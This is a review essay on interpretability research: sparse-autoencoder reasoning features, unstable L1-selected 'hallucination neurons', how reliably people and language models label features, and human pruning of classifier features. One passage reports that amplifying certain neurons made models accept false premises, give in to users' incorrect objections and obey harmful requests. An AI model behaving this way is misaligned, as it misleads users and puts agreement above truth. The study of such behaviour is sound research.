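Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view of reasoning features in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They observed that models that write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1, consistently use words associated with human reasoning. They hypothesised that these words correspond to specific moments of reasoning inside the model.

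In keeping with that hypothesis, they selected features by defining a vocabulary of reasoning words and scoring each feature by how selectively it activated on those words. They then interpreted the high-scoring features manually and used them for steering. Ma and colleagues count this study among those giving strong evidence that SAEs can find directions that separate reasoning-style text from other text.

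The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Selecting features by their response to certain words should produce features that respond to those words, so this sensitivity would not refute Galichin and colleagues' observations. But Galichin and colleagues treat the words as signs of an internal process, while Ma and colleagues argue that a feature could detect only the words.

It is hard to determine by manual inspection whether a feature responds to reflection or only to a word that often accompanies it. If a feature fires on "wait", nearly all of its top-activating examples in a reasoning dataset will show the model doubting or revising its work, so a reader could reasonably label it "reflection". To check that label, the reader needs passages that use "wait" in an unrelated way, such as somebody waiting for a bus, and passages where the model corrects itself without using the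 word.

Successful steering would not show that a feature represents more than a word, either. Amplifying a feature for "wait" can make a model write the word more often, and the model may then reconsider its answer because that is what usually follows the word in its training data. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to word use and answer length improved scores on reasoning benchmarks. A more informative experiment would compare steering the feature with inserting the word directly. If both had the same effect, there would be little reason to think the feature represents anything more than the word.

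Ma and colleagues also did not retest the features that Galichin and colleagues had chosen. They used the same SAE, which has 65,536 features and was applied to a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but they selected their own top 100 features by Cohen's d. On that model, 77% of the candidates from s1K and 59% from General Inquiry were at least weakly token-driven, and none of the 40 features they examined more closely passed. They did not steer the model, so their results do not rule out gains from steering it. Some of the manually chosen features might also have passed their tests.

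### The claim for hallucination neurons

A detector can also choose units that predict the behaviour when many other units would predict it equally well. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six language models for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They collected correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For each neuron, they measured the size of its output relative to the total output of its layer while the model wrote the answer.

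They then trained a probe with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons in the model. On TriviaQA, the probe's accuracy ranged from 70% to 84%, 14 to 20 percentage points higher than that of a probe trained on the same number of random neurons.

Probes on the H-Neurons also did better than probes on random neurons on biomedical questions and on questions that people had typed into a search engine. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, they did better in five of the six models. In the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons reached 43.1% and the random neurons 50.6%. Random neurons reached 56% to 68% on TriviaQA, which suggests that many neurons carry some information about whether an answer is false.

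Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's incorrect objections and obey harmful requests, although the increase was not always steady. The researchers concluded that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply at the expense of truth.

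### Why an L1 penalty picks one unit from a group

Suppose that neurons A and B have identical activations and that the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the signal they share. It could put all the weight on A, all of it on B, or half on each, and its predictions would be the same. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. That sum is 1 in all three cases, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them.

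Real neurons are rarely identical. If A fits the sample slightly better than B, the probe can give all the weight to A. With a slightly different sample, it may select B instead. The probe is accurate in both cases, but a researcher who sees only the selected neuron would report a different "hallucination neuron" each time.

An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Putting all the weight on one neuron gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while putting half on each of two gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so training spreads the weight across both. This usually leaves many neurons with small weights, which makes the result harder to read but shows that several neurons carry the signal.

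If the goal is only to detect false answers, it matters little that the selected set of neurons isn't unique, because any set that predicts well will do. It matters much more for editing and explanation. A researcher who switches off neuron A may leave neuron B producing the same effect, and one who studies A may credit that one neuron with an effect produced by a group.

### Retesting the hallucination neurons

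In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with two related models, Gemma 3 4B and a medical version called MedGemma 4B. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Their program counted refusals as wrong, so ten honest refusals to a question would enter the data as hallucination. The probe may therefore partly detect questions that the model cannot answer.

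The neurons still predicted the labels. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma scored 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ and 0.628 on the search questions of NQ-Open. MedGemma scored somewhat lower on all three.

Cavus and colleagues report that their gains on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed Gao and colleagues' gains, but theirs are differences in AUROC from a trivial baseline, while Gao and colleagues' are differences in accuracy from random neurons. The new Gemma probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 71% on TriviaQA, 92% on BioASQ and 63% on NQ-Open. The original accuracies for that model were 77%, 71% and 71%. Even this comparison is approximate because the labels differ.

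The researchers then ran five diagnostics to test whether the selected neurons were the only good candidates. Three of these examine the selection within one dataset. One counts the selected neurons that have a close partner outside the set, meaning a neuron whose activations correlate with theirs, positively or negatively, at a strength above 0.7. Another repeats the selection on five resampled versions of the data and compares the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. The third checks how many of the neurons selected with an L1 penalty also rank at the top with an L2 penalty.

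| Diagnostic for Gemma 3 4B | Level that raises concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a close partner outside the set | Above about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average similarity between resampled selections | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1 selections also at the top with L2 | Below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

All nine results fall on the worrying side of the cut-offs. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are rules of thumb, and BioASQ's 0.69 only just misses one. Even so, the results are what one would expect if the L1 penalty were choosing representatives from larger groups. A similarity of 0.47 means two selections of ten neurons would share about six.

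The fourth diagnostic compares interventions on the selected neurons with interventions on random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, switching off Gemma's nine selected neurons reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons reduced it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. On BioASQ, switching off MedGemma's selected neurons reduced accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while switching off random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

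Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect beyond the random baseline. However, their significance test compares switching off the selected neurons with no intervention, while the claim requires a comparison with switching off random neurons. The drop in accuracy also fits poorly with the name "hallucination neurons", since removing a cause of false answers should make answers more accurate. The model may have refused more often and the program counted those refusals as errors, which would explain the drop. The researchers did not test whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities.

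The fifth diagnostic tests whether the same neurons are selected across datasets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA selection and MedGemma's BioASQ selection shared three. Random draws from 348,160 neurons would produce far fewer than four shared neurons, so the selections aren't entirely arbitrary. One neuron in layer 16 was shared both between Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ selections and between the two models, so it is a good candidate for ablation on its own.

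Moving probes between datasets gave the clearest sign that the selected set of neurons was not unique. The NQ-Open probe scored an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected for the two datasets did not overlap. Two separate sets of neurons could therefore rank the same answers fairly well. But the NQ-Open probe's balanced accuracy on BioASQ was only 54%, so its threshold for calling an answer false did not transfer.

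Cavus and colleagues conclude that the original work detected a real signal but did not locate it in a unique set of neurons. The evidence supports that conclusion, at least for these two closely related models. The causal claim is less certain than the predictive one.

### Checks to run before anyone reads the examples

Some of these faults are easy to detect automatically, and finding them early saves a person from explaining a list that would change with the next sample. One check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole selection. This removes any real link between the texts and the concept, so anything the detector then finds is due to chance. If it flags 200 features with the true labels and an average of 20 with shuffled ones, chance could account for about a tenth of the original list.

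The shuffle has to keep related examples together. If a dataset contains ten answers to each question, all ten should receive the same shuffled label, because answers to one question resemble each other. The researcher must also repeat every step that used the labels, including any early filter that reduced the number of units, with the shuffled labels. Testing only the final ten neurons would ignore the fact that the detector selected them from hundreds of thousands of candidates.

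Ma and colleagues' candidates would easily pass this label-shuffling check. With 1,000 texts on each side and 16,384 features, the largest d from chance alone would be roughly 0.2, far below the averages on their lists, so the features do distinguish the two collections. But shuffling the labels breaks the features' link with the word "wait" as thoroughly as their link with reasoning, so the check can't reveal that the dataset confounds the two.

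Resampling tests whether the list depends on a few particular texts. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses resampling when looking for patterns in DNA and RNA. The tool reduces each model to ten input properties, then checks whether the same properties appear in random subsamples of the data. It also tests each property's association with the outcome separately and measures how much accuracy the model loses without that property.

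Like ablation, the last of these tests can make an input seem unnecessary when another input carries the same information. Such redundancy can also make a selection unstable, so that the list includes A one time and B another, even though the signal they share is present every time.

Researchers can avoid both mistakes by grouping near-duplicate units, identified by strong correlations across a broad body of text, before selecting any. They then run the resampling and removal tests on whole groups. If A appears in one sample and B in the next, the group counts as stable. Cavus and colleagues did not measure stability this way, so some of the turnover in their selections may have been between near-duplicates. As a related control for future work, they propose intervening on neurons that correlate with the selected ones.

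The texts used for grouping need as much care as the texts used for selection. In a sample of only French and English texts, a unit for accented letters and a unit for French would look like duplicates. Telling them apart requires texts in another language with accented letters, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

Near-duplicate texts can also make a selection look more reliable than it is, if one copy is used to choose a unit and the other to test it. In one experiment, Saveliev and colleagues used 5,789 segments from 1,362 larger stretches of DNA, and they put all segments from the same stretch in either the training set or the test set. The equivalent for language models is to keep answers to the same question, or passages from the same document, in the same set.

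A stable list may still be incomplete. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, select SAE features with an L1 penalty and then test on separate data whether the features left out would improve the prediction. If they would, the program relaxes the penalty to admit more. They note that even a set that passes is only one of many that could serve their purpose. An inspector would therefore find it more useful to see each selected feature alongside closely related ones, since one feature's puzzling examples may make sense beside the examples for the others.

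## Tests of how reliably people and language models read a feature

After the automatic checks, a reader has to decide what each selected unit responds to. Researchers test that judgement by asking the reader to predict something new, such as which of two images will activate the unit more strongly. Readers usually succeed when one input resembles the unit's strongest examples and the other is unrelated. They do much worse when the difference is smaller, and people and language models seem to fail on many of the same inputs.

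### One neuron read on several datasets

In an early test, researchers read the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, a language model released in 2018. The sentences seemed to share a single, simple concept. When the researchers read the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset, the apparent meaning changed. The neuron was encoding something far more complex than either concept. Directions that combine many neurons produced the same illusion, so studying directions instead of neurons, as SAEs do, does not by itself prevent it.

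The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, since common text collections cover only a narrow range of possible English. A reader who saw only health questions could label a neuron "medicines" even if it also fired on football results.

A second reader given the same health questions would also say "medicines", so agreement between readers would not expose the mistake. Reading the unit on several datasets might expose it, but even a label that fits the unit on all of them has been tested only on the kinds of text they contain.

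### Predicting which image activates a unit

A unit's label is hard to mark as right or wrong because nobody knows the correct one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided this problem by asking people to predict a unit's response without naming the concept. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The correct choice is the image with the higher measured activation, and a guess is right half the time.

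The researchers drew 767 units at random from nine image models, so they could not favour the units that were easiest to explain. They recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 30 people judged each unit.

Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models when the reference examples were real images. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials and guessed right in half of the rest. Synthetic reference images, which a program generates by adjusting an image until it strongly activates the unit, helped less for every model.

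These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new images is among the most activating in the dataset and the other is among the least. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. With real reference images, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

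The harder task would be unfair if the images that activate a feature most strongly formed a separate group with its own meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This makes a separate group less likely, although several kinds of image with overlapping activations could still produce a smooth curve.

The drop in accuracy for a unit was only weakly related to how well people had predicted it in the easy task. A curator who keeps the units with the clearest top examples will therefore not necessarily keep the ones whose ordinary behaviour is clearest. Larger models were not easier to read. The nine models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some of the newest were harder to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The participants were not specialists and could not look up further examples, so an experienced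 researcher might do better.

Human trials are also expensive. The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a program that picks the new image most similar to any of the nine strongly activating images. The program measures similarity by comparing how an image-recognition network responds to each image.

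In the earlier layers of one model, the program predicted people's choices moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. People may partly have been matching appearances there instead of working out what the unit detects. The program predicted choices less well in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues used their measure mainly on an early layer.

### What activating examples leave out

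SAE features can also behave differently at weaker activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported blinded ratings that favoured SAE features over neurons, but cautioned that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt quote this passage in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026).

Even if a reader saw every text that activates a feature, those texts would not show what the feature misses. If they were all harmful requests, the reader might label the feature "harmful requests" and use it to monitor a model, but the feature might fire on only a third of such requests.

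In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) designed a test for these misses. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. Sensitivity resembles recall but doesn't require naming the concept or labeling a dataset first.

For each feature, the researchers collected 15 activating examples from a sample of 2 million tokens. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five came from a random draw that favoured higher activations. Each example contained the activating token and the ten tokens on each side of it. The researchers gave the examples to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity was the share of those ten texts that activated it.

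The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini examples but no description of the feature, because in early trials adding an automatically written description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After looking at samples, they concluded that some descriptions were too general and imprecise.

In the main experiment, the researchers sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE. They excluded any feature that had too few examples or that stopped firing on more than 10% of its examples when those examples were shortened. Only 2,061 features remained, so the results provide little evidence about rare features or those that need long context.

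Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues nonetheless describe this as "many interpretable features".

With only ten texts per feature, chance could explain some of these low scores. A feature that truly activates on 70% of similar texts would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. It would almost never activate on two or fewer, so the 23 lowest scores are stronger evidence that those features miss much of their apparent concept.

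Sensitivity also fell on average as SAEs became wider, across seven types of SAE and sizes of up to a million features. Researchers often use a wider SAE hoping to find more specific concepts, but they may also get more features that fire on only some instances of the concept the features' examples suggest.

### Blinded ratings of the missed texts

A feature might stay inactive on a new text because GPT-4.1-mini had written a poor imitation. To check for this, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare new texts with a feature's activating examples. Each new text was a real example that activated the feature, an imitation that had failed to activate it, or an imitation written for a different feature. The raters did not know which kind they were judging.

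| Text being judged | Number of texts | Rated "indistinguishable" from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% |
| Imitation that fails to activate it | 62 | 79% |
| Imitation written for another feature | 16 | 0% |

The raters called only one of the 62 failed imitations "unrelated", so poor writing doesn't explain most of the failures. The researchers included only features with high automated scores, where low sensitivity would be most surprising.

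In these ratings, resemblance alone also gave almost no information about whether the feature fired. Raters easily rejected texts written for another feature, but they called a text "indistinguishable" almost as often when the feature did not fire as when it did. The ratio of the two rates, 83 to 79, is about 1.05. With only 24 real examples, the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

A feature that doesn't fire on the new text may be unreliable, firing on some instances of a concept and missing others for no good reason, or it may track a narrower property that the raters didn't notice, such as a grammatical pattern shared by all the original examples. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but in both cases someone who relied on the obvious label would wrongly expect the feature to fire.

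### How language models describe and score features

In automated interpretation, a language model writes a description of a feature, and a second model often tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will activate. The test measures the accuracy of those predictions, so nobody has to judge whether the description sounds right.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of this test to evaluate a new way of training SAEs. A language model read 15 texts that activated a feature, with the activating words and their activation strengths marked, and described the feature in at most 30 words. A second language model received the description and 15 new texts in random order, and listed which ones it expected to activate the feature. The score was the share of the 15 new texts it classified correctly.

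Another version, which Ronge and colleagues quote from earlier research, scores the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Unlike yes-or-no predictions, this takes into account how strongly the feature activates. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a feature activated at about 55 on "circular" and about 17 on "cylindrical". Its description listed both words without distinguishing them, which a yes-or-no score would not penalise.

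The same example shows how easy the test can be. According to the description, the feature fires on words for round or circular shapes. Nine of the 15 new texts contain no such word. They include a list of countries, a question about Facebook and a sentence about American football coaches. A judge who knew only that the feature involved shapes could reject all nine. Even a judge who answered "none" every time would score 60% if the feature fired on the other six.

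One of those six texts is harder because it mentions the "eleventh round" of a competition. A feature for the word "round" should fire on it, but a feature for round shapes should not. This text can therefore distinguish the two descriptions, but it counts for only one fifteenth of the score.

Some automatic judges rate the examples without making predictions. In one prompt from *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model reads a description with a feature's activating examples and rates, from 1 to 5, how consistently the most strongly activating words share one clear property. The prompt includes a warning against accepting vague descriptions such as "things" or "important words". But because the judge is given only activating examples, a feature that misses half the instances of its concept could still receive a 5.

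Automated scores can be too low as well as too high. Tian and colleagues found features that had low interpretability scores but activated reliably on similar texts. When they inspected these features, most seemed interpretable, and they attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the automated evaluation. A program that discards every feature below a cut-off would lose some useful ones.

### Agreement with human annotators

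Researchers often justify using a language model to read features by comparing it with people. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* for RouteSAE, an SAE that takes activations from several layers of a model. They randomly selected 100 features and gave the same activating texts to GPT-4o and to human annotators. Each reader classified a feature as low-level, high-level or "undiscernible" and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5.

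People and GPT-4o put nearly the same percentage of features in each category. Shi and colleagues interpret this as strong agreement, but matching percentages don't show that the two agreed about individual features. If people called half the features low-level and the other half high-level, and GPT-4o did the reverse, their percentages would be identical even though they disagreed about every feature.

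Most differences in the interpretability ratings were smaller than two points. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, especially since GPT-4o's average for RouteSAE was above 4.4. A judge who gave every feature a 4 without reading it would be within one point of any rating of 3, 4 or 5.

Keeping only activations above a threshold also made the features look clearer. When the researchers raised the threshold, interpretability scores rose and the number of features fell. As with the image units, readers found the strongest activations easiest to understand. A high score may therefore be little evidence of what a feature does below the threshold.

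In a more informative comparison by Jin and colleagues, three annotators repeated the whole describe-then-predict task on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the predictions, disagreeing on 10, 15 and 11 texts. Much of this agreement could come from easy rejections, though, because a typical test includes so many unrelated texts.

The researchers also compared the scores that people and GPT-5-mini gave each feature. The correlations were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, a much weaker match than on single predictions. A correlation of 0.74 means that one set of scores accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the other. The correlation matters more to a curator who wants to keep the clearest features, because it reflects whether people and the model would rank them in a similar order.

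Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 as the judge hardly changed the average scores, and the correlations between the two judges' scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, so the results don't depend heavily on which of the two is used. This is weaker evidence that either model scores accurately, since both come from the same company and may have similar faults.

### High scores for untrained models

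The strongest objection to these scores is Heap and colleagues' (2025) report that scores can also be high for features of randomly initialised transformers. A transformer is the type of network used in most language models, and a randomly initialised one has the weights it starts with before any training. Klindt and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had already tested whether untrained models contain directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons.

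An untrained model could produce a feature that scores well because the model still receives a different input for each word, and some of that difference carries through its layers. An SAE trained on its activations could learn a feature that fires on the word "circular". A language model would describe this feature correctly and predict when it fires almost perfectly, even though the untrained model has learned nothing about shapes.

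The description would be accurate in this case, but the high score would not show that the model had learned the concept or used it to produce text. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers have themselves recommended treating automatic descriptions as hypotheses.

Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model would give the scores a baseline. If features scored 0.92 on average in the trained model and 0.88 in the untrained one, most of the 0.92 would reflect properties of the text that any network preserves. Features that depend on meaning would be better evidence of learning. A feature that fires on "round" in "a round table" but not in "the final round" distinguishes two uses of one word, which an untrained model is unlikely to do consistently.

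Human readers have the same problem, because the activating examples contain no information about whether the model was trained. Someone who saw the untrained model's "circular" feature would find its examples perfectly consistent and would probably keep it.

### Testing descriptions on close negatives

A more demanding test can at least expose descriptions that are too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. They test descriptions on close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but should count as negative examples.

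Suppose a feature fires only on words for round shapes, but its description says "words describing shapes". The test contains five texts that activate the feature and ten that don't. If those ten are about elections and recipes, the judge classifies all 15 correctly. If they instead mention squares and triangles, the judge predicts that the feature will fire on all 15 and gets only five right. The description's score falls from 100% to 33%, although only the ten texts have changed.

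Close negatives can also help separate features with similar themes, which Ronge and colleagues found hard to tell apart in their tests of SAE features. For example, two features might both fire on texts about coffee, one in response to the drink and the other in response to cafés. If the comparison texts were random, the label "coffee" would predict both features fairly well. Testing them on sentences about making coffee at home and about cafés that serve only tea would show which feature responds to the drink and which to cafés.

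Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also divide each description into components, so that a feature with several meanings does not have to fit under one vague phrase. Their program refines its explanations in repeated rounds by following a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improved the descriptions and that testing on close negatives revealed biases in existing methods.

The choice of close negatives determines which errors the test can find. If a program takes similar sentences from texts where the feature was inactive, some may be real instances of the concept that the feature missed. These would lower the score of a sensible description, and a curator would have to decide whether to narrow the description or reject the feature. If the program uses only sentences outside the concept, the test can't detect these misses, so someone would also need to measure sensitivity.

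### Errors that people and language models share

The comparison by Jin and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many mistakes people and language models share. In their main evaluation, GPT-5-mini predicted activations correctly about 92% of the time on the two types of SAE that the annotators also read. At that rate, it would make about 36 mistakes in 450 predictions, and so would each annotator if they were equally accurate.

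If a person and GPT-5-mini were each 92% accurate and made their 36 mistakes independently, they would both be wrong on only about three texts and would disagree on about 66. They disagreed on 12 on average, which would require them to share about 30 of their 36 mistakes. This is approximate, because the 92% comes from a larger set of features and the annotators may have been more or less accurate. But independent errors could produce so much agreement only if both readers were far more accurate than 92%.

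The people and the language models worked from the same activating examples and followed nearly the same instructions, so misleading examples would affect both. The sensitivity experiment also suggests this. GPT-4.1-mini wrote some texts that it treated as similar to the examples but that did not activate the feature, and people rated 79% of those texts "indistinguishable".

Automatic measures that don't use a language model can have the same blind spot. Klindt and colleagues scored a unit's interpretability by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. A unit whose top five images all show dogs would score well even if it didn't respond to most other dogs and responded moderately to cars. The program's predictions, like people's, became less accurate when the researchers used less extreme images.

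Because people and language models share these errors, their agreement is limited evidence that a description is correct. A person who approves a description written by a language model may only have found the same pattern in the same examples. The same problem arises when a language model replaces the person who chooses which features to ablate, since matching the person's choices would not show that those choices were right.

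People and language models make some different errors. People could often interpret features with noisy, low automated scores, so having a person review features with low scores but high sensitivity could recover useful ones. People may also make mistakes when defending their own hypotheses, which these tests could not measure because the annotators had none. When a person and a model have both accepted a feature, a third reading of the same examples is unlikely to reveal much.

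## Experiments in which people removed features from classifiers

A more direct test of curation is to let people remove parts of a model and then measure its accuracy on new data. Researchers have mostly run this experiment on classifiers. "Feature" has several meanings in this work, such as the words a classifier counts, its hidden units and the named concepts it relies on, and people have removed all of these.

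### Removing words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran an early version of the experiment. They trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. The posts contain clues unrelated to religion, such as authors' names. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on other posts from the collection, but only 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would score 50%.

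The researchers explained the classifier's decisions with LIME, a method that approximates a classifier around one text with a simple linear model, whose weights show which words influenced the decision. Ten crowd workers each read explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked words to delete. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier separately for each worker, which produced ten classifiers. Five new workers edited each of these, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers.

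Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages and spent less than 11 minutes on each chain of three edits. It improved more when a program showed the workers posts whose explanations covered many important words than when it showed them posts chosen at random.

Ribeiro and colleagues did not compare the workers' deletions with random ones. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of words, chosen at random from the explanations, since these contain the classifier's most influential words. Deleting random words from the whole vocabulary would probably change little.

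### How FIND turns answers into edits

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, applied the idea to hidden units. Their main classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a text. Each network had 30 filters, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. The network keeps each filter's highest activation, so every text becomes a list f of 30 numbers. The final layer calculates the probability of each class as

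p = softmax(Wf + b)

where W contains each unit's weight for each class, b is a set of constants, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The procedure then has five steps:

1. For each unit, the program records the phrase that activated it most strongly in each training text.
2. It displays these phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger activations. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his".
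3. Ten crowd workers choose the class to which the cloud is relevant, or answer that it could be either.
4. The program disables the unit unless the majority chooses the class that the unit's weights favour.
5. It sets the unit's weights to zero and retrains only the final layer on the original data.

If workers link the "love" word cloud to positive reviews but the unit's weights favour the negative class, the program disables the unit. Workers don't see which class the weights favour, so they don't know which answer would keep the unit enabled. Most manual inspection lacks this useful blinding.

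### Accuracy before and after FIND

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested the method on small, biased and shifted datasets, averaging results over three networks for each task. They measured macro F1, which gives each class equal weight.

| Training data | Test data | Units disabled, of 30 | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 restaurant reviews | Same source | 10 | 0.732 | 0.743 |
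| 100 product reviews | Same source | 10 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | Same source | 11.3 | 0.950 | 0.934 |
| Abusive and harmless texts | Same source | 12 | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| Newsgroup posts on religion | Same source | 14.3 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts on religion | Web pages | 14.3 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Same source | 6 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 6 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
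| Clothing reviews | Mixed product reviews | 6 | 0.793 | 0.797 |

For the two small datasets, the researchers used the workers' answers to rank the units instead of taking a majority vote, then divided the units into three groups of ten and disabled each group in turn. On restaurant reviews, disabling the top ten reduced macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, disabling the middle ten reduced it to 0.710, and disabling the bottom ten raised it to 0.743. Because every edit removed ten units, the differences show that the workers could tell which units mattered. The 0.011 gain is less convincing because it is well below the standard deviation of about 0.04 across networks. On product reviews, even the bottom ten contained some useful information.

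In the biographies, most surgeons were men and most nurses were women, so the classifier learned to use gender as a clue. The researchers measured bias by comparing the error rate for each gender with the overall rate. Suppose the classifier mistakes 5% of all surgeons for nurses, but 2% of the men and 17% of the women. The bias score is the sum of the two gaps, 3 and 12 percentage points, or 0.15. Disabling the units that the workers rejected reduced this score from 0.250 to 0.163. A second score, for nurses mistaken for surgeons, fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

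The workers had kept units for phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which indicate both gender and occupation. The researchers then asked one annotator to disable every unit whose prominent phrases included a gendered word. The annotator disabled only slightly more units, 12 on average, but the two scores fell further, to 0.118 and 0.085.

On abusive texts, the workers' choices made the bias worse, raising the first score from 0.232 to 0.303. They had again kept units that combined abuse with gender. The annotator's stricter rule reduced the score to 0.205, but it disabled 18 units and lowered macro F1 to 0.743. The researchers devised this rule after seeing the workers fail, so its success needs confirmation on other data. A program could also have applied the rule, since the researchers already had a list of gendered words for measuring the bias.

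The clearest gain came in the experiment with newsgroup posts, where many of the "atheism" units had learned people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling these units and others that had been rejected improved results on the web pages but worsened them on newsgroup posts, where the names were still good clues. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a version of their classifier on data from which many misleading words had been removed by hand. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on the web pages and fell from 94.0% to 88.6% on the posts. A researcher who tested only on newsgroup posts would have rejected both edits.

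The clothing reviews had no such obvious flaw. Workers rejected units that responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews but didn't make them positive. The gains on other kinds of review were statistically significant but below one percentage point.

In the tests on biased and shifted data, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not compare their results with those from disabling random units, or from retraining the final layer without disabling anything. The improvement on the web pages is large enough to take seriously, but without those comparisons the tests cannot show how much of it required human judgement.

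### Pruning named concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the comparison with random removal. A concept bottleneck model makes its decision from a list of scores for named concepts. To build one from an existing image model, the researchers gave each concept a direction c in the model's activations. For an image with activations f(x), the score for concept i is

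sᵢ = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²

which measures how far the activations extend along that direction. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and a person can prune a concept by setting its weight for that class to zero.

Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers edited models in nine scenarios. Each model sorted photographs into five classes, and the training photographs for one class contained a misleading cue. In one scenario, every training photograph of a keyboard contained a cat, while the test photographs of keyboards did not. Participants saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. Their task was to remove concepts that might stop the model from working well in the real world. They did not know what the cue was, and learned the effect on accuracy only after finishing all nine scenarios.

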